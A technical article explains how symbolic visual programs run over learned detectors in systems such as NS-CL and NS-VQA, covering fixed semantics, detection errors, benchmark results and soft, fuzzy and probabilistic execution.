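# Symbolic visual programs over learned detectors: what the program fixes and what it leaves to the detectors

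## Visual programs, their executors and their learned detectors

A visual program is a formal expression, built from a fixed set of operations, that a computer runs on an image to get an answer or a decision about a class. Many systems that use such programs do visual question answering, which means they take an image and a question in ordinary language, such as "how many cubes are behind the sphere?", and return a short answer. The parts of such a question also appear in many other questions, so a system that handles each part separately and combines them by general rules should be able to handle combinations that were not in its training data. This hope is a major reason people build systems this way.

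The *program writer*, a parser or language model, first turns the question into a program in a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small formal language with its own operations and types. The *executor* then runs the program step by step on the image and returns the answer. Some steps need a fact about the image, such as whether an object is red or is a cube. For these, the executor calls a *primitive*, a basic predicate that the program uses without defining it. A neural network, loosely called a detector, computes the primitive. The designer writes the executor's rules by hand, and training does not change them. The system therefore has *fixed semantics*, meaning that the values of a program's primitives determine the program's value.

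*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes NS-VQA, a system that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Its vision networks find the objects in a scene and record each object's shape, size, colour, material and position in a table. Another network turns the question into a sequence of operations. Deterministic Python functions then run this sequence on the table, without using the image again.

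### Syntax, semantics and two kinds of word

Two terms from logic help describe what such an executor does. *Syntax* covers which strings of symbols are well formed, and *semantics* covers what makes a well-formed string true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) explains that a formal language is only a set of strings over an alphabet and has no meaning by itself. A program has no meaning by itself either. `Exist(Filter(Red, Scene))` is a string of characters, and if a programmer renamed Red to Q7 throughout the programs, the executor and its detectors, every program would return the same result as before.

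An *interpretation* gives sentences their meaning. It consists of a domain, which is the non-empty set of things under discussion, and a function that gives every non-logical word its extension. The extension of a one-place predicate like "red" is a set of members of the domain, such as the red ones. The extension of a two-place predicate like "left of" is a set of ordered pairs. The logical words ("not", "and", "or", "there is") have clauses instead of extensions. For example, "not θ" is true exactly when θ is not true, "θ and ψ" exactly when both are, and "there is an x such that θ" exactly when some member of the domain makes θ true. It follows from the clauses that if two interpretations share a domain and agree on the non-logical words in a sentence, they agree on whether the sentence is true. Interpreting a description therefore requires only a domain and extensions for its non-logical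 words.

A logic that includes identity can express counts without a separate counting operation. For example, "there are at least two red things" becomes $\exists x\,\exists y\,(\text{Red}(x) \wedge \text{Red}(y) \wedge x \neq y)$, and larger numbers need longer formulas of the same shape. Visual programs have a Count operation because these formulas are tedious to write out.

*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) describes the learned visual concept "orange" as grounding to the set of orange objects, and "left" to all pairs (A, B) in which A is left of B. That is the aim, but the network trained for "orange" may fire on a different set of objects. A predicate's *grounding* is the actual relation between its name and the inputs on which its network fires.

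A designer of visual systems can get by without a general account of which words are logical, because in practice whatever the executor defines is fixed and whatever it passes to a network is learned. Philosophers have not agreed on where logical vocabulary ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* notes that "If Socrates is human and mortal, then he is mortal" generally counts as a logical truth, while "If Socrates is orange, then he is colored" does not, although it is also necessary and can be known without looking. *Characterizing Invariance* discusses one proposed test, which is whether an expression keeps its extension when the individuals in the domain are swapped. The usual logical words pass this test, as do "exists" and "count", but "cat" and "cube" fail it.

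### Running "there is a red cube left of a sphere"

As a formula, the description is

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(\text{Red}(x) \wedge \text{Cube}(x) \wedge \text{Sphere}(y) \wedge \text{LeftOf}(x,y)\big).$$

To write it as a program one needs a DSL, and the one that Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, designed will do. It has thirteen operations, each with types for its inputs and its output. Scene returns all the objects in the picture. Filter takes a set of objects and keeps those with a given property. Relate takes one object and returns everything that stands in a given relation to it. Exist turns a set into a truth value: true if the set has a member, false if it has none. (The paper's own list of operations glosses Exist as "Query if the set is empty", but the implementation gives a high value to a non-empty set, and the implementation is what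 counts.) The program is

```
Exist(Filter(Red, Filter(Cube, Relate(Left, Filter(Sphere, Scene)))))
```

and the executor works from the inside out. No symbol for "and" appears. One Filter around another does that job, since an object has to pass both. The DSL also has Intersection and Union, though it has no operation for "not".

Suppose the picture shows, from left to right, a red cube *a*, a blue sphere *b* and a green cube *c*, and the detectors return only true or false and make no mistakes. Then the extension of Red is {*a*}, the extension of Cube is {*a*, *c*}, and the extension of Sphere is {*b*}. LeftOf holds of the pairs (*a*, *b*), (*a*, *c*) and (*b*, *c*).

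| Step | Operation | What the detectors contribute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scene | the three objects | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
| 2 | Filter(Sphere) | only *b* is a sphere | {*b*} |
| 3 | Relate(Left) | only *a* is left of *b* | {*a*} |
| 4 | Filter(Cube) | *a* is a cube | {*a*} |
| 5 | Filter(Red) | *a* is red | {*a*} |
| 6 | Exist | nothing | true |

The formula is also true, with *a* for x and *b* for y. If the question instead asks for a *green* cube left of a sphere, steps 1 to 4 run as before. At step 5 the executor looks for green objects in {*a*}, finds none, and Exist returns false. A method that only checked whether each word matched something in the picture would wrongly return true, because the scene does contain a green thing, a cube, a sphere and something left of the sphere. The executor gets it right because it passes a particular set of objects from each step to the next.

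The formula and the program disagree on some scenes because Relate requires exactly one reference object. If there are two spheres, the formula still has a truth value, since a red cube to the left of either one is enough to make it true, but the executor stops and reports an ambiguous reference. If there are no spheres, the formula is false, but the executor stops because it has no reference object. The designer of the DSL therefore has to choose what "a" means. Mao and colleagues ran into the ambiguity problem when they moved from questions to captions such as "There is a box right of a cylinder", and they adopted a different DSL for the captions.

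The detectors can also be wrong. If the network for Red fires on *c* instead of *a*, step 5 returns the empty set and the answer is false, even though the executor has applied every rule correctly. If the network fires on all three objects, the answer is true, which is correct, even though the predicate is useless because it does not distinguish between them.

With three objects there are 8 possible extensions for each of Red, Cube and Sphere, and 512 for LeftOf, which makes 262,144 interpretations. The formula is true in 95,167 of them and false in the rest. The clauses for "and" and "there is" fix that split for every picture with three objects, before anyone trains a network. The detectors alone determine which of the 262,144 interpretations a given picture receives.

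### Handing the whole sentence to a network

A system can apply a description to an image with no program at all. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, built one in which a recurrent network reads the description *w* and compresses it into a vector, while a second network turns the image *x* into a vector of the same length. The probability that the image fits the description is

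$$f(x; w) = \sigma\big(\text{encode}(w)^\top\, \text{rep}(x)\big),$$

the product of the two vectors squashed into the range from 0 to 1. Given "there is a red cube left of a sphere", such a model has no step that computes the set of spheres. Training settles what "left of" contributes to the score, and also whether "red cube" behaves like "red and a cube". The researchers remark that any structure the interpreter has is "wrapped up inside the black box of *f*".

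They used the model to build a classifier that bases its decision on a description alone. The classifier gets four images that share a concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and judges whether a fifth image shows it too. The fifth image does so half the time. A separate network proposes candidate descriptions. The system keeps the one that scores best on the four examples and classifies the fifth image by running *f* with that description. Test accuracy was 70%, against 64% for the best method that did not base its decision on a description and 50% for guessing.

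Two further findings are more relevant to what the descriptions mean. The inferred descriptions rarely matched the true concept, even when the classification was correct; in one case, recognizing that the concept involved a circle was enough. And when Andreas and colleagues gave the system the true description, accuracy rose only to 78%. The remaining errors could come from the image features, from how the network interpreted "near", or from how it combined the two, and a single score per image is not enough to distinguish these causes. A larger or better-trained network would presumably make fewer errors, but the source of those that remained would be no easier to locate.

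This matters because the description is both the classifier's only parameter for the task and what a person reads to find out what the classifier does. Someone who reads "a blue shape near a yellow triangle" will predict the decision on a new image from the ordinary meaning of those words, and the prediction is good only if the interpreter applies roughly the same meaning. With a neural interpreter, one has to trust that training taught it the meaning of each whole sentence, including sentences it never saw in training. With an executor, one has to trust only the detectors and the program. For example, eight colours, three shapes and four spatial relations give 2,304 captions that place one coloured shape in relation to another, but all of them are built from only fifteen predicates. A person can test those predicates on labelled objects and read the rules that combine them.

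Andreas and colleagues had a good reason for avoiding programs. Program synthesis needs a human designer to supply the basic operations, and nobody can write by hand a procedure that recognises a small dog, whereas a network can learn to do so from captions. Visual programs partly overcome this problem because their predicates are learned and only the combinations are written by hand. But a designer must still supply the basic operations, so a program can't handle a description that uses "most" or "about to fall" until somebody adds an operation or trains a detector for it.

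### From module networks to generated code

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) began this line of systems with *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, in which they assembled a new network for each question out of small trained modules. One of their questions, "Is there a red shape above a circle?", is close to the red cube example. Two modules locate the red shapes and the circles, a third shifts attention upward from the circles, a fourth combines the results, and a fifth checks whether anything remains. NS-VQA followed in 2018 with its hand-written executor. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (2019) also used a hand-written executor and learned its predicates from images with questions and answers, without labels for the objects' properties. In VisProg, which Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) presented in *Visual Programming*, the language model GPT-3 writes the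 program without seeing the image, and an interpreter runs it line by line, calling ready-made vision models or ordinary code. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had a language model write unrestricted Python for the same purpose.

Over these eight years, the division between fixed and learned parts shifted in both directions. In the module networks, even "and" and "not" are modules with trained weights, and their designers call the approach "crucially not logical". In ViperGPT, by contrast, code can define a spatial word. One generated program finds the car on the left by detecting all the cars in a picture, sorting them by the horizontal centre of their boxes and taking the first, so only "car" depends on a network. So whether a word is logical is a poor guide to whether a given system defines it or learns it.

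In the small scene above, the fixed rules sort the interpretations but cannot choose among them. For any system of this family, we can therefore ask how much of its programs' meaning the rules settle, and whether the unexplained part lies in the detectors, in whatever wrote the program, or in mislabeled information that passes between them.

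## What a fixed executor guarantees

A domain-specific language has fixed semantics when its designer has given every operation a type and a function, and training changes neither. The type lists what kinds of value the operation accepts and what kind it returns. The function computes the output from the inputs. In the language of the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL), for example, Count takes a set of objects and returns an integer, the number of members. If $\text{val}_x(e)$ is the value of an expression $e$ on an image $x$, and $F_f$ is the function that the designer gave to the operation $f$, then every rule has the form

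$$\text{val}_x\big(f(e_1,\dots,e_n)\big) = F_f\big(\text{val}_x(e_1),\dots,\text{val}_x(e_n)\big).$$

The right-hand side depends on the image only through the values of the parts. Filter therefore gets information about the image only from its inputs, and a word elsewhere in the question can't change what it does. Networks supply the innermost values. For example, the extension of Red on $x$ is the set of objects in $x$ on which the network for Red fires.

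The types matter because program writers make mistakes. When an operation receives a value of the wrong type, the NS-VQA system of Yi and colleagues raises an error flag and picks a random answer from the possible outputs of the last operation. A malformed program can therefore sometimes get the right answer by chance.

### Right parts, right answer

Because the semantics are fixed, the answer is guaranteed to be correct if the program expresses the question and every primitive it calls is correct about the image. The proof starts with the innermost expressions, whose values are correct by assumption. Each function then turns correct inputs into a correct output, and the last output is the answer. Only the primitives the program calls need to be correct, so a question about red things gets a correct answer even if the network for Sphere is useless.

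If the answer is wrong, then a primitive or the program was wrong. But wrong detectors can produce a right answer by luck, so a right answer doesn't prove that the program and its primitives were correct.

Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, came close to testing the guarantee directly. They used GQA, which has 22 million machine-generated questions about 130,000 real photographs. GQA supplies programs for the questions and, for the training and validation photographs, scene graphs, which list the objects with their attributes and relations. Their executor, ∇-FOL, has no trainable parameters. Given the annotated scene graphs and programs, it answered 96% of the validation questions correctly. The researchers checked the other 4% by hand and found that almost all involved annotation mistakes.

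They then kept the annotated programs but replaced the scene graphs with a trained network that judges objects from a standard detector's features. Accuracy fell to 51.86%. The two figures come from different splits of GQA, but both runs used the same rules to combine judgments, so perception must account for nearly all of the loss. On photographs, then, the guarantee still held, but perception did not meet its condition for at least 48% of the questions.

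### Consistency, substitution and reuse

Some consequences of fixed semantics hold even when the detectors are wrong. "There is a red cube left of a sphere" implies "there is a cube" under every interpretation of the predicates. An executor working with true and false will never answer yes to the first and no to the second about the same image, however badly the network for Cube performs, because both programs use the same extension of Cube. An end-to-end network does not guarantee this. The inference from "*a* is left of *b*" to "*b* is right of *a*", however, depends on what "left" and "right" mean. If Left and Right have separately learned concept vectors, the executor will not enforce it.

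GQA's consistency score measures how consistently a model answers logically related questions. Amizadeh and colleagues measured 88.35% for ∇-FOL. MAC, a network that reasons through a series of learned attention steps, scored 79.13%, and LXMERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of images and text, scored 84.48%. Both networks were more accurate than ∇-FOL, with MAC answering 55.37% of questions correctly and LXMERT 61.07%. ∇-FOL presumably falls short of 100% consistency because many related questions depend on word meaning, and because it uses probabilities and a cut-off instead of true and false.

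The same researchers also tried loosening the rules by adding a network that reads all the predicates in a question and adjusts each operator's output, so that a weak signal for "broken" can count for more in "broken wooden chair". With this addition, the value of an expression no longer depends only on its parts. Accuracy rose from 51.45% to 54.76%, but consistency fell from 87.22% to 84.48%. While detectors are poor, fixed semantics reduce accuracy somewhat, because context helps to guess what a bad detector missed.

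Substitution is another consequence. Anyone can replace a part of a program with another part that has the same value on the image, and the answer stays the same. Mao and colleagues give two programs that both ask whether the cube and the sphere have the same colour:

```
AEQuery(Color, Filter(Cube), Filter(Sphere))
Exist(Filter(Sphere, AERelate(Color, Filter(Cube))))
```

AEQuery compares an attribute of two objects, and AERelate returns everything that shares an attribute with one object. The paper calls the two programs equivalent, which is true if the scene has exactly one cube and one sphere. If there are two spheres, the AEQuery program stops because "the sphere" is ambiguous, while the AERelate program returns true if either sphere matches. An engineer can also replace the network for Cube with a smaller one, and every program will return the same value as before on any image where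 the two networks agree.

Designers probably care most about reuse. Red's contribution to a program doesn't depend on the rest of the program, so a network for Red that is right about a picture when the question is short is also right when the question is long or of a type not used in training. To take advantage of this, a designer needs a way to train the predicates to be accurate, preferably without labelling every object by hand.

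### How the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner works

NS-CL learns its predicates on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solids with machine-generated questions.

A pretrained detector called Mask R-CNN proposes a box for each object. Another network, ResNet-34, turns each box into a vector of features. It also adds features of the whole image, because a box alone doesn't show whether its object is large or where it stands. For each attribute, such as shape or colour, a neural operator maps the object's features to a vector in a space reserved for that attribute. Cube, Sphere and Cylinder are learned vectors in the shape space. NS-CL compares object and concept by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

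$$\Pr[o_i \text{ is a cube}] = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\langle \text{ShapeOf}(o_i),\, v^{\text{Cube}}\rangle - \gamma}{\tau}\right).$$

The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and the constants γ and τ shift and scale the similarity. If γ were 0.2 and τ were 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 would give a probability of 0.95, and a similarity of 0.1 would give 0.27. For a relation such as Left, NS-CL joins the features of two objects and classifies the pair in the same way. The grounding of "cube" is therefore a vector plus the networks that place objects near it or far from it, and neither contains a definition of a cube that a person could read.

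The parser is a recurrent network that builds the program from the question as a tree, starting with the outermost operation. Before the parser runs, hand-coded rules pick out the concept words and group neighbouring ones. In "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?", they find an attribute, an object concept, a relation and another object concept. The parser then chooses the operations Query, Filter, Relate and Filter and fills in the concepts from the question. It encodes each concept word only by its type, so it can also parse questions with concept words that weren't in its training questions.

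Both halves of the system learn only from images, questions and answers. During training the executor works with scores between 0 and 1, so an error in the answer can pass back through it to the concept vectors and feature networks. This method doesn't work for the parser because programs are discrete. The parser learns by REINFORCE, which samples programs and makes those that lead to the right answer more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong program that happens to give the right answer also gets a reward of 1.

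Neither half of the system can learn much until the other is roughly right, so Mao and colleagues train with a curriculum. It starts with questions about single objects ("What is the shape of the red object?") in scenes of three objects, moves on to short questions with relations, and ends with all CLEVR questions, in scenes of up to ten objects. They freeze the perception networks at the start of that last stage, then train everything together. Without the gradual increase in objects, perception stayed near random guessing, even on the easiest questions. Without the gradual increase in program length, joint training did not converge.

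Using 5,000 images with 20 questions each, NS-CL reached 98.9% on the CLEVR validation questions and classified object properties with about 99% accuracy. When the researchers ran the parser's programs on the true scene descriptions, more than 99.9% of the answers were right. By the conditional guarantee, nearly all of NS-CL's wrong answers must therefore come from errors in vision.

A 98.9% score is higher than the guarantee alone implies, because most classification mistakes don't change the answer. If a question involves ten objects and four concepts, and each of the forty classifications is independently right 99% of the time, then all forty are right only 67% of the time. But if the network wrongly classifies a blue sphere as red, a question about red cubes still gets the right answer, because another Filter removes the sphere.

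NS-VQA has a similar executor and scored slightly better on CLEVR, at 99.8%, but it needs more labels. Yi and colleagues trained its vision networks on 4,000 scenes with an outline and a full list of attributes for every object. They also trained its parser on 270 questions paired with correct programs before continuing with REINFORCE. Accuracy fell to 89.5% with 180 programs and 74.4% with 90. The executor did not change, so these losses came from incorrect programs.

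### Evidence that fixed composition helps

The most direct test of reuse is to train on small scenes and short programs and test on larger scenes and longer programs. Mao and colleagues trained on CLEVR scenes with fewer than six objects and programs less than five operations deep. They compared NS-CL with MAC and with IEP and TbD, which follow an explicit program but carry out its steps with trained neural modules. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

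| Test questions | NS-CL | TbD | IEP | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scenes, short programs | 98.9 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Small scenes, any program | 98.9 | 94.5 | 92.1 | – |
| Any scene, short programs | 98.7 | 94.3 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| Any scene, any program | 98.8 | 91.9 | 90.9 | – |

NS-CL lost 0.1 points between the first row and the last, while IEP lost 5.2 and TbD lost 6.9. The test isolates execution and doesn't measure how well the systems understand new kinds of sentence, because the researchers had already trained the parsers of all three program-based systems on the full data, including long questions. The other systems cannot count sets of arbitrary size, so the researchers also removed questions that involve counting more than six objects, which favours those systems.

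With a tenth of the training images, the differences are larger. NS-CL fell from 99.2% to 98.9%, TbD from 99.1% to 54.2% and MAC from 98.9% to 67.3%. The paper's explanation is that TbD and MAC have to learn from data how to count and combine, while NS-CL has to learn only its concepts and how to parse questions. This seems more likely than an advantage from knowing where the objects are, because TbD and MAC reached only 55.0% and 68.4% on the small training set even when they were given the objects' outlines. The 2025 survey by Mao and colleagues gives a smaller lead at this data size, 14% over all baselines, presumably because it includes a stronger competitor.

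The learned concepts can also be reused with a different DSL. For the caption DSL, the researchers trained a new parser but left the concepts unchanged. NS-CL judged 97.0% of image-caption pairs correctly, against 68.9% for a conventional network. On the subset of captions that the question-answering DSL can express without ambiguity, TbD did as well as NS-CL (97.0% against 96.9%). NS-CL's advantage over TbD is therefore coverage, because TbD's modules are tied to the question-answering DSL and can't handle the remaining captions.

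In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) found that the program writer limits reuse. They wrote questions that recombine familiar CLEVR phrases in ways the original data never contains. One asks whether a rubber object that is the same size as a gray cylinder is also the same colour as a small shiny block. NS-VQA's parser lost accuracy on these questions. So did the networks of trained modules, which often failed even when given the correct programs. A fixed executor can't fail in that way. Bahdanau and colleagues used symbolic programs in CLEVR's own DSL to compute the correct answers to their questions.

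A network that has learned what symbols refer to may still be unable to combine them. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this on picture puzzles such as Sudoku. A model trained to go from the picture to the solution in a single step failed on unfamiliar digits, new constraints and puzzles that require longer chains of deduction, while a model also trained on multi-step reasoning did well on all of them. They conclude that grounding is necessary for composition but not sufficient. The comparison does not cleanly isolate grounding, because their "grounding-only" model learned from finished solutions and not from labels for the digits. Still, the result fits the CLEVR figures, where the designer supplied the ability to combine concepts.

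### What the designer has to supply

NS-CL uses no labelled programs or attributes, but it relies on a good deal of other knowledge. People wrote its thirteen operations to suit CLEVR's questions, and the list of concept words was known in advance. Mask R-CNN learned from 4,000 generated images with a box around every object. The curriculum also sorts questions by the depth of their underlying programs, which requires knowing something about those programs. That information was readily available because CLEVR's questions come from templates, but it would not be for questions that people ask about their own photographs.

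Mao and colleagues also tested NS-CL on photographs, using VQS, a set of questions for which people have marked the relevant image regions. An existing grammatical parser supplied the programs, and pretrained networks supplied the objects and their features. Choosing among 18 candidate answers, NS-CL performed about as well as MAC and a simple network that scores image, question and answer together, so it lacked the large advantage it had on CLEVR. NS-CL still provides a readable program with little loss of accuracy, but photographs contain more varied objects, the questions use a looser vocabulary, and the hand-written rules no longer cover most of what is difficult.

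Later work points to vision as the main obstacle. *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (2021), which presents another symbolic executor for GQA, reports 56.13% accuracy with symbolic scene descriptions and 53.00% with visual features. Using programs from a different parser changed the final accuracy by only 0.1 points. *Open-World Visual Reasoning by a Neuro-Symbolic Program of Zero-Shot Symbols* (Burghouts et al., 2024) pairs a symbolic program with a pretrained vision-language model. The program found 13 of 15 leaking pipes. In a search for tools left on the floor, it missed one because the model did not recognise a grinder as a tool, and another because the model did not recognise the floor.

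In their 2025 survey, Mao and colleagues name the predefined DSL and the predefined list of concepts as the main limitations of this approach, and describe attempts to relax both. One is to make each word its own concept and determine the concept's type from the word's grammar, so that an adjective such as "orange" becomes a property of objects without being listed in advance. Another is to have a language model write the program and to initialize a new concept vector for every symbol it introduces. Replacing the DSL with ordinary Python would allow loops and recursion but make the concepts harder to learn, because the training signal has to pass back through the program's entire execution. Later systems, some by the same researchers, extend the method to relations among three objects in 3D scenes, to human motion and to robots. Mao and colleagues note that these systems were developed separately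 and share little. Designing a curriculum automatically also remains an open problem.

### The list of objects is learned too

In logic, an interpretation starts with a given domain of objects. In NS-CL and NS-VQA, a network produces the domain, because Scene returns whatever objects the detector has found. NS-VQA drops every proposed box with a score under 0.9, so none of its programs can refer to an object whose box scores lower than that.

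Suppose a scene has three cubes, two red and one blue, and the blue one stands half hidden behind a large sphere. The detector misses the blue cube, while the networks for Red and Cube are perfect on every object that has a box. Asked how many cubes there are, the system answers two. "Is every cube red?" also goes wrong. NS-CL's language has no operation for "every", but one can compare the number of cubes with the number of red cubes:

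```
CEqual(Filter(Cube, Scene), Filter(Red, Filter(Cube, Scene)))
```

The true numbers are three and two, so the correct answer is no. The executor finds two and two and answers yes. Each step after Scene is correct for the objects it received, so checking the colours and shapes of the listed objects will reveal no mistake. The guarantee still holds, but only because Scene is one of the primitives that must be correct.

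The harm a detection error can do depends on the type of question, as the next table shows for perfect predicates. It covers false boxes on which the Cube network fires, whether or not the Red network does too.

| Question | An object has no box | A box has no object |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cube? | a true yes can become no | a true no can become yes |
| How many cubes? | the count can be too low | the count can be too high |
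| Is every cube red? | a true no can become yes | a true yes can become no |
| What colour is the cube? | with two cubes, the system may answer about one instead of reporting an ambiguity | with one cube, the system may report an ambiguity |

"Every" and "how many" also require more of the detector than "there is". A detector that finds each object independently with 95% probability finds all of ten cubes only 60% of the time. At 99% per object, it still misses at least one of the ten cubes in about 10% of scenes.

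These errors are rare in CLEVR, where objects are few and mostly in plain view, but common in scenes from the game Minecraft, where objects often hide one another. Yi and colleagues report that most of NS-VQA's wrong answers there came from heavily occluded objects, and one of NS-CL's failures involved a pig behind a large tree. NS-CL did better overall, with 93.3% against NS-VQA's 87.7%. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to NS-VQA's training, which matches each detected box to a labelled object and copies its labels, so a badly placed box trains the predicates on wrong labels.

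The same kind of damage can occur when a system learns a new concept from a single example. FALCON (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022), a successor to NS-CL, uses a sentence to find the example in a picture and then computes a vector for the new word. If the detector has missed a small or half-hidden object, the program may pick out the wrong thing. The vector then reflects that wrong object, and the error can carry over into later questions that use the word.

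## Running a program on scores instead of truth values

An executor that works with true and false gives the cleanest guarantees, but gradient descent, the usual way to train a detector, does not work through it. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that improves the answer, so the answer has to change a little whenever a score changes a little. Suppose the network for Red gives an object a score of 0.30 and the executor treats anything above 0.5 as red. If training raises the score to 0.31, the executor still treats the object as not red and the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer doesn't indicate which way to move the score.

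*Soft execution* avoids this problem by running the program on the scores. Every operation then needs a function that accepts a score such as 0.3. When all the scores are 0 or 1, the function should give the same result as the original operation.

### The operators of NS-CL

Mao and colleagues supply such functions for their DSL. In a scene with *n* objects, a set is a list of *n* scores, where $s_i$ is the probability that object *i* belongs to the set. In the table, $s$ and $t$ are sets, $r_i$ is object *i*'s score for Red, $L_{j,i}$ is the score for "*i* is left of *j*", and $u$ is a reference to a single object.

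| Operation | Value on scores |
|---|---|
| Scene | 1 for every object |
| Filter(Red, *s*) | $\min(s_i, r_i)$ for each object |
| Intersection(*s*, *t*) | $\min(s_i, t_i)$ for each object |
| Union(*s*, *t*) | $\max(s_i, t_i)$ for each object |
| Exist(*s*) | $\max_i s_i$ |
| Count(*s*) | $\sum_i s_i$ |
| Relate(Left, *u*) | $\sum_j u_j L_{j,i}$ for each object |
| CLessThan(*s*, *t*) | $\sigma\big((\sum_i t_i - \sum_i s_i - 0.5)/0.25\big)$ |

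AERelate works like Relate, with a score for "has the same colour" in place of $L$. CGreaterThan is CLessThan with the sets swapped. The formula for CEqual appears to contain a misprint, because it would give a value near 0 for two sets of three objects each.

Relate needs one reference object, so the executor has to turn a set of scores into a choice. It applies a softmax to the log-odds of the scores, which comes to dividing each object's odds by the total:

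$$u_i = \frac{s_i/(1-s_i)}{\sum_j s_j/(1-s_j)}.$$

These weights always add up to 1, so the soft executor never raises an error when a reference is ambiguous or empty. If the red cube in "there is a red cube left of a sphere" stands between two spheres that both score 0.9, each sphere gets a weight of one half. The cube is left of only one of them, so the program returns 0.5, although the logical formula is true.

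A scene with no spheres can give a worse result. Suppose three cubes stand in a row with the red one on the left. Each scores 0.01 for Sphere, so each gets a third of the weight. The red cube is left of the other two, which together hold two thirds of the weight, so the program returns 0.67, which amounts to "yes".

The operators also affect what the detectors learn. If the answer to "Is there a red object?" should have been yes, training corrects the score of only the highest-scoring object, because the program takes the maximum. If a count is wrong, training corrects the scores of all the objects, because the count is their sum.

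Mao and colleagues note that one can return to definite values after training and run the program as NS-VQA does. With the same detectors, the program can then give different answers than it does when run on scores.

### Four objects, each red with a score of 0.4

Suppose a scene has four objects and the network for Red gives each a score of 0.4. If a yes requires a score above 0.5, the program's answers depend on the rules for combining the scores.

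| Rules | Is there a red object? | How many red objects are there? |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL's soft operators | 0.4, so no | 1.6, so about two |
| Threshold at 0.5, then true and false | no | none |
| Independent probabilities | $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$, so yes | 1.6 on average |

With the soft operators, the program returns both that there is no red object and that there are about two. An executor working with true and false can't produce this contradiction. Each soft operator computes something sensible. The maximum is the probability that the highest-scoring object is red, and the sum is the expected number of red objects. But to decide whether there is a red object, the program needs the probability that at least one object is red, and the maximum is not that probability.

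The methods disagree less as the detectors become more certain. If each object scores 0.02 for red, the maximum is 0.02, the sum is 0.08, and the probability of at least one red object, assuming independence, is also about 0.08, so every method gives the answer "none". The choice of rules therefore probably matters little on CLEVR, where NS-CL's detectors are rarely wrong, and more on photographs.

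### Boolean, fuzzy and probabilistic execution

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) lists classical, fuzzy and probabilistic logic among the options for combining networks with symbolic rules. A classical, or Boolean, executor applies a threshold to every score, then uses the ordinary definitions of "and", "or" and "not". A fuzzy executor computes the score of a compound expression from the scores of its parts. A probabilistic executor considers every way the basic facts could turn out and adds up the probabilities of those that make the whole formula true.

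Two short formulas separate them. If an object scores 0.6 for Red, and "not red" gets the remaining 0.4, the results are as follows.

| Rule for "and" | "red and red" | "red and not red" |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean, threshold at 0.5 | true | false |
| Fuzzy, minimum | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fuzzy, product | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Fuzzy, $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Probability of the whole formula | 0.6 | 0 |

In classical logic, "red and red" means the same as "red", and "red and not red" is always false. The minimum satisfies only the first law, and the product satisfies neither. The rule in the fourth row, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, satisfies only the second.

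No fuzzy rule for "and" can satisfy both classical laws. Suppose Red scores 0.5, so that "not red" also scores 0.5. The rule then receives the same two numbers for "red and red" as for "red and not red", so it must return the same result for both. The laws require 0.5 for "red and red" and 0 for "red and not red".

Boolean execution keeps every classical law but treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. A fuzzy executor that uses minimum for "and" and maximum for "or" keeps many classical laws, including the one that turns "not (red or cube)" into "not red and not cube". But it loses the laws that "red or not red" is always true and "red and not red" is always false. The probabilistic method keeps all the classical laws, because equivalent formulas are true in exactly the same cases.

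The probabilistic method instead gives up the rule that the value of an expression depends only on the values of its parts. When Red scores 0.5, "red" and "not red" both have probability 0.5, but "red and red" has probability 0.5 while "red and not red" has probability 0. The executor therefore has to track which facts each part depends on, which can take a lot of computation. Ten objects and four concepts give forty basic facts, with about 1.1 trillion possible combinations of truth values, though many formulas have shortcuts like the calculation of $0.6^4$ above.

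### Equivalent programs with different values

A fuzzy executor can give different values to two formulas that mean the same thing. "Red" is logically equivalent to "red and (cube or not cube)", since the part in brackets is always true. But if the executor takes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", an object that scores 0.9 for red and 0.5 for cube gets 0.9 on the first formula and 0.5 on the second, because uncertainty about its shape lowers the score even though shape is irrelevant.

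This also affects the two NS-CL programs that Mao and colleagues call equivalent, both of which test whether the cube and the sphere have the same colour. Suppose a scene has one cube and one sphere. The sphere scores only 0.6 for Sphere, the pair scores 0.8 for having the same colour, and the networks' other scores are all nearly certain.

The program built on AEQuery returns 0.8, because the softmax gives the sphere nearly all the weight when no other object is a likely candidate. The program built on Exist returns 0.6, because Filter takes the minimum of 0.6 and 0.8. With an answer threshold of 0.7, the AEQuery program answers yes and the Exist program answers no. An engineer can still replace one part of a program with another that has the same score, but logically equivalent parts may no longer have the same score.

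### What the independence assumption costs

The scores alone do not determine the probability that at least one of the four objects is red. If the objects are independent, it is 0.87. If odd lighting means that either all four objects are red or none is, each is still red with probability 0.4, but the probability of at least one red object falls to 0.4, the value the maximum gave. At the other extreme, if the scene always contains one or two red objects, the probability is 1. The expected count is 1.6 in all three cases.

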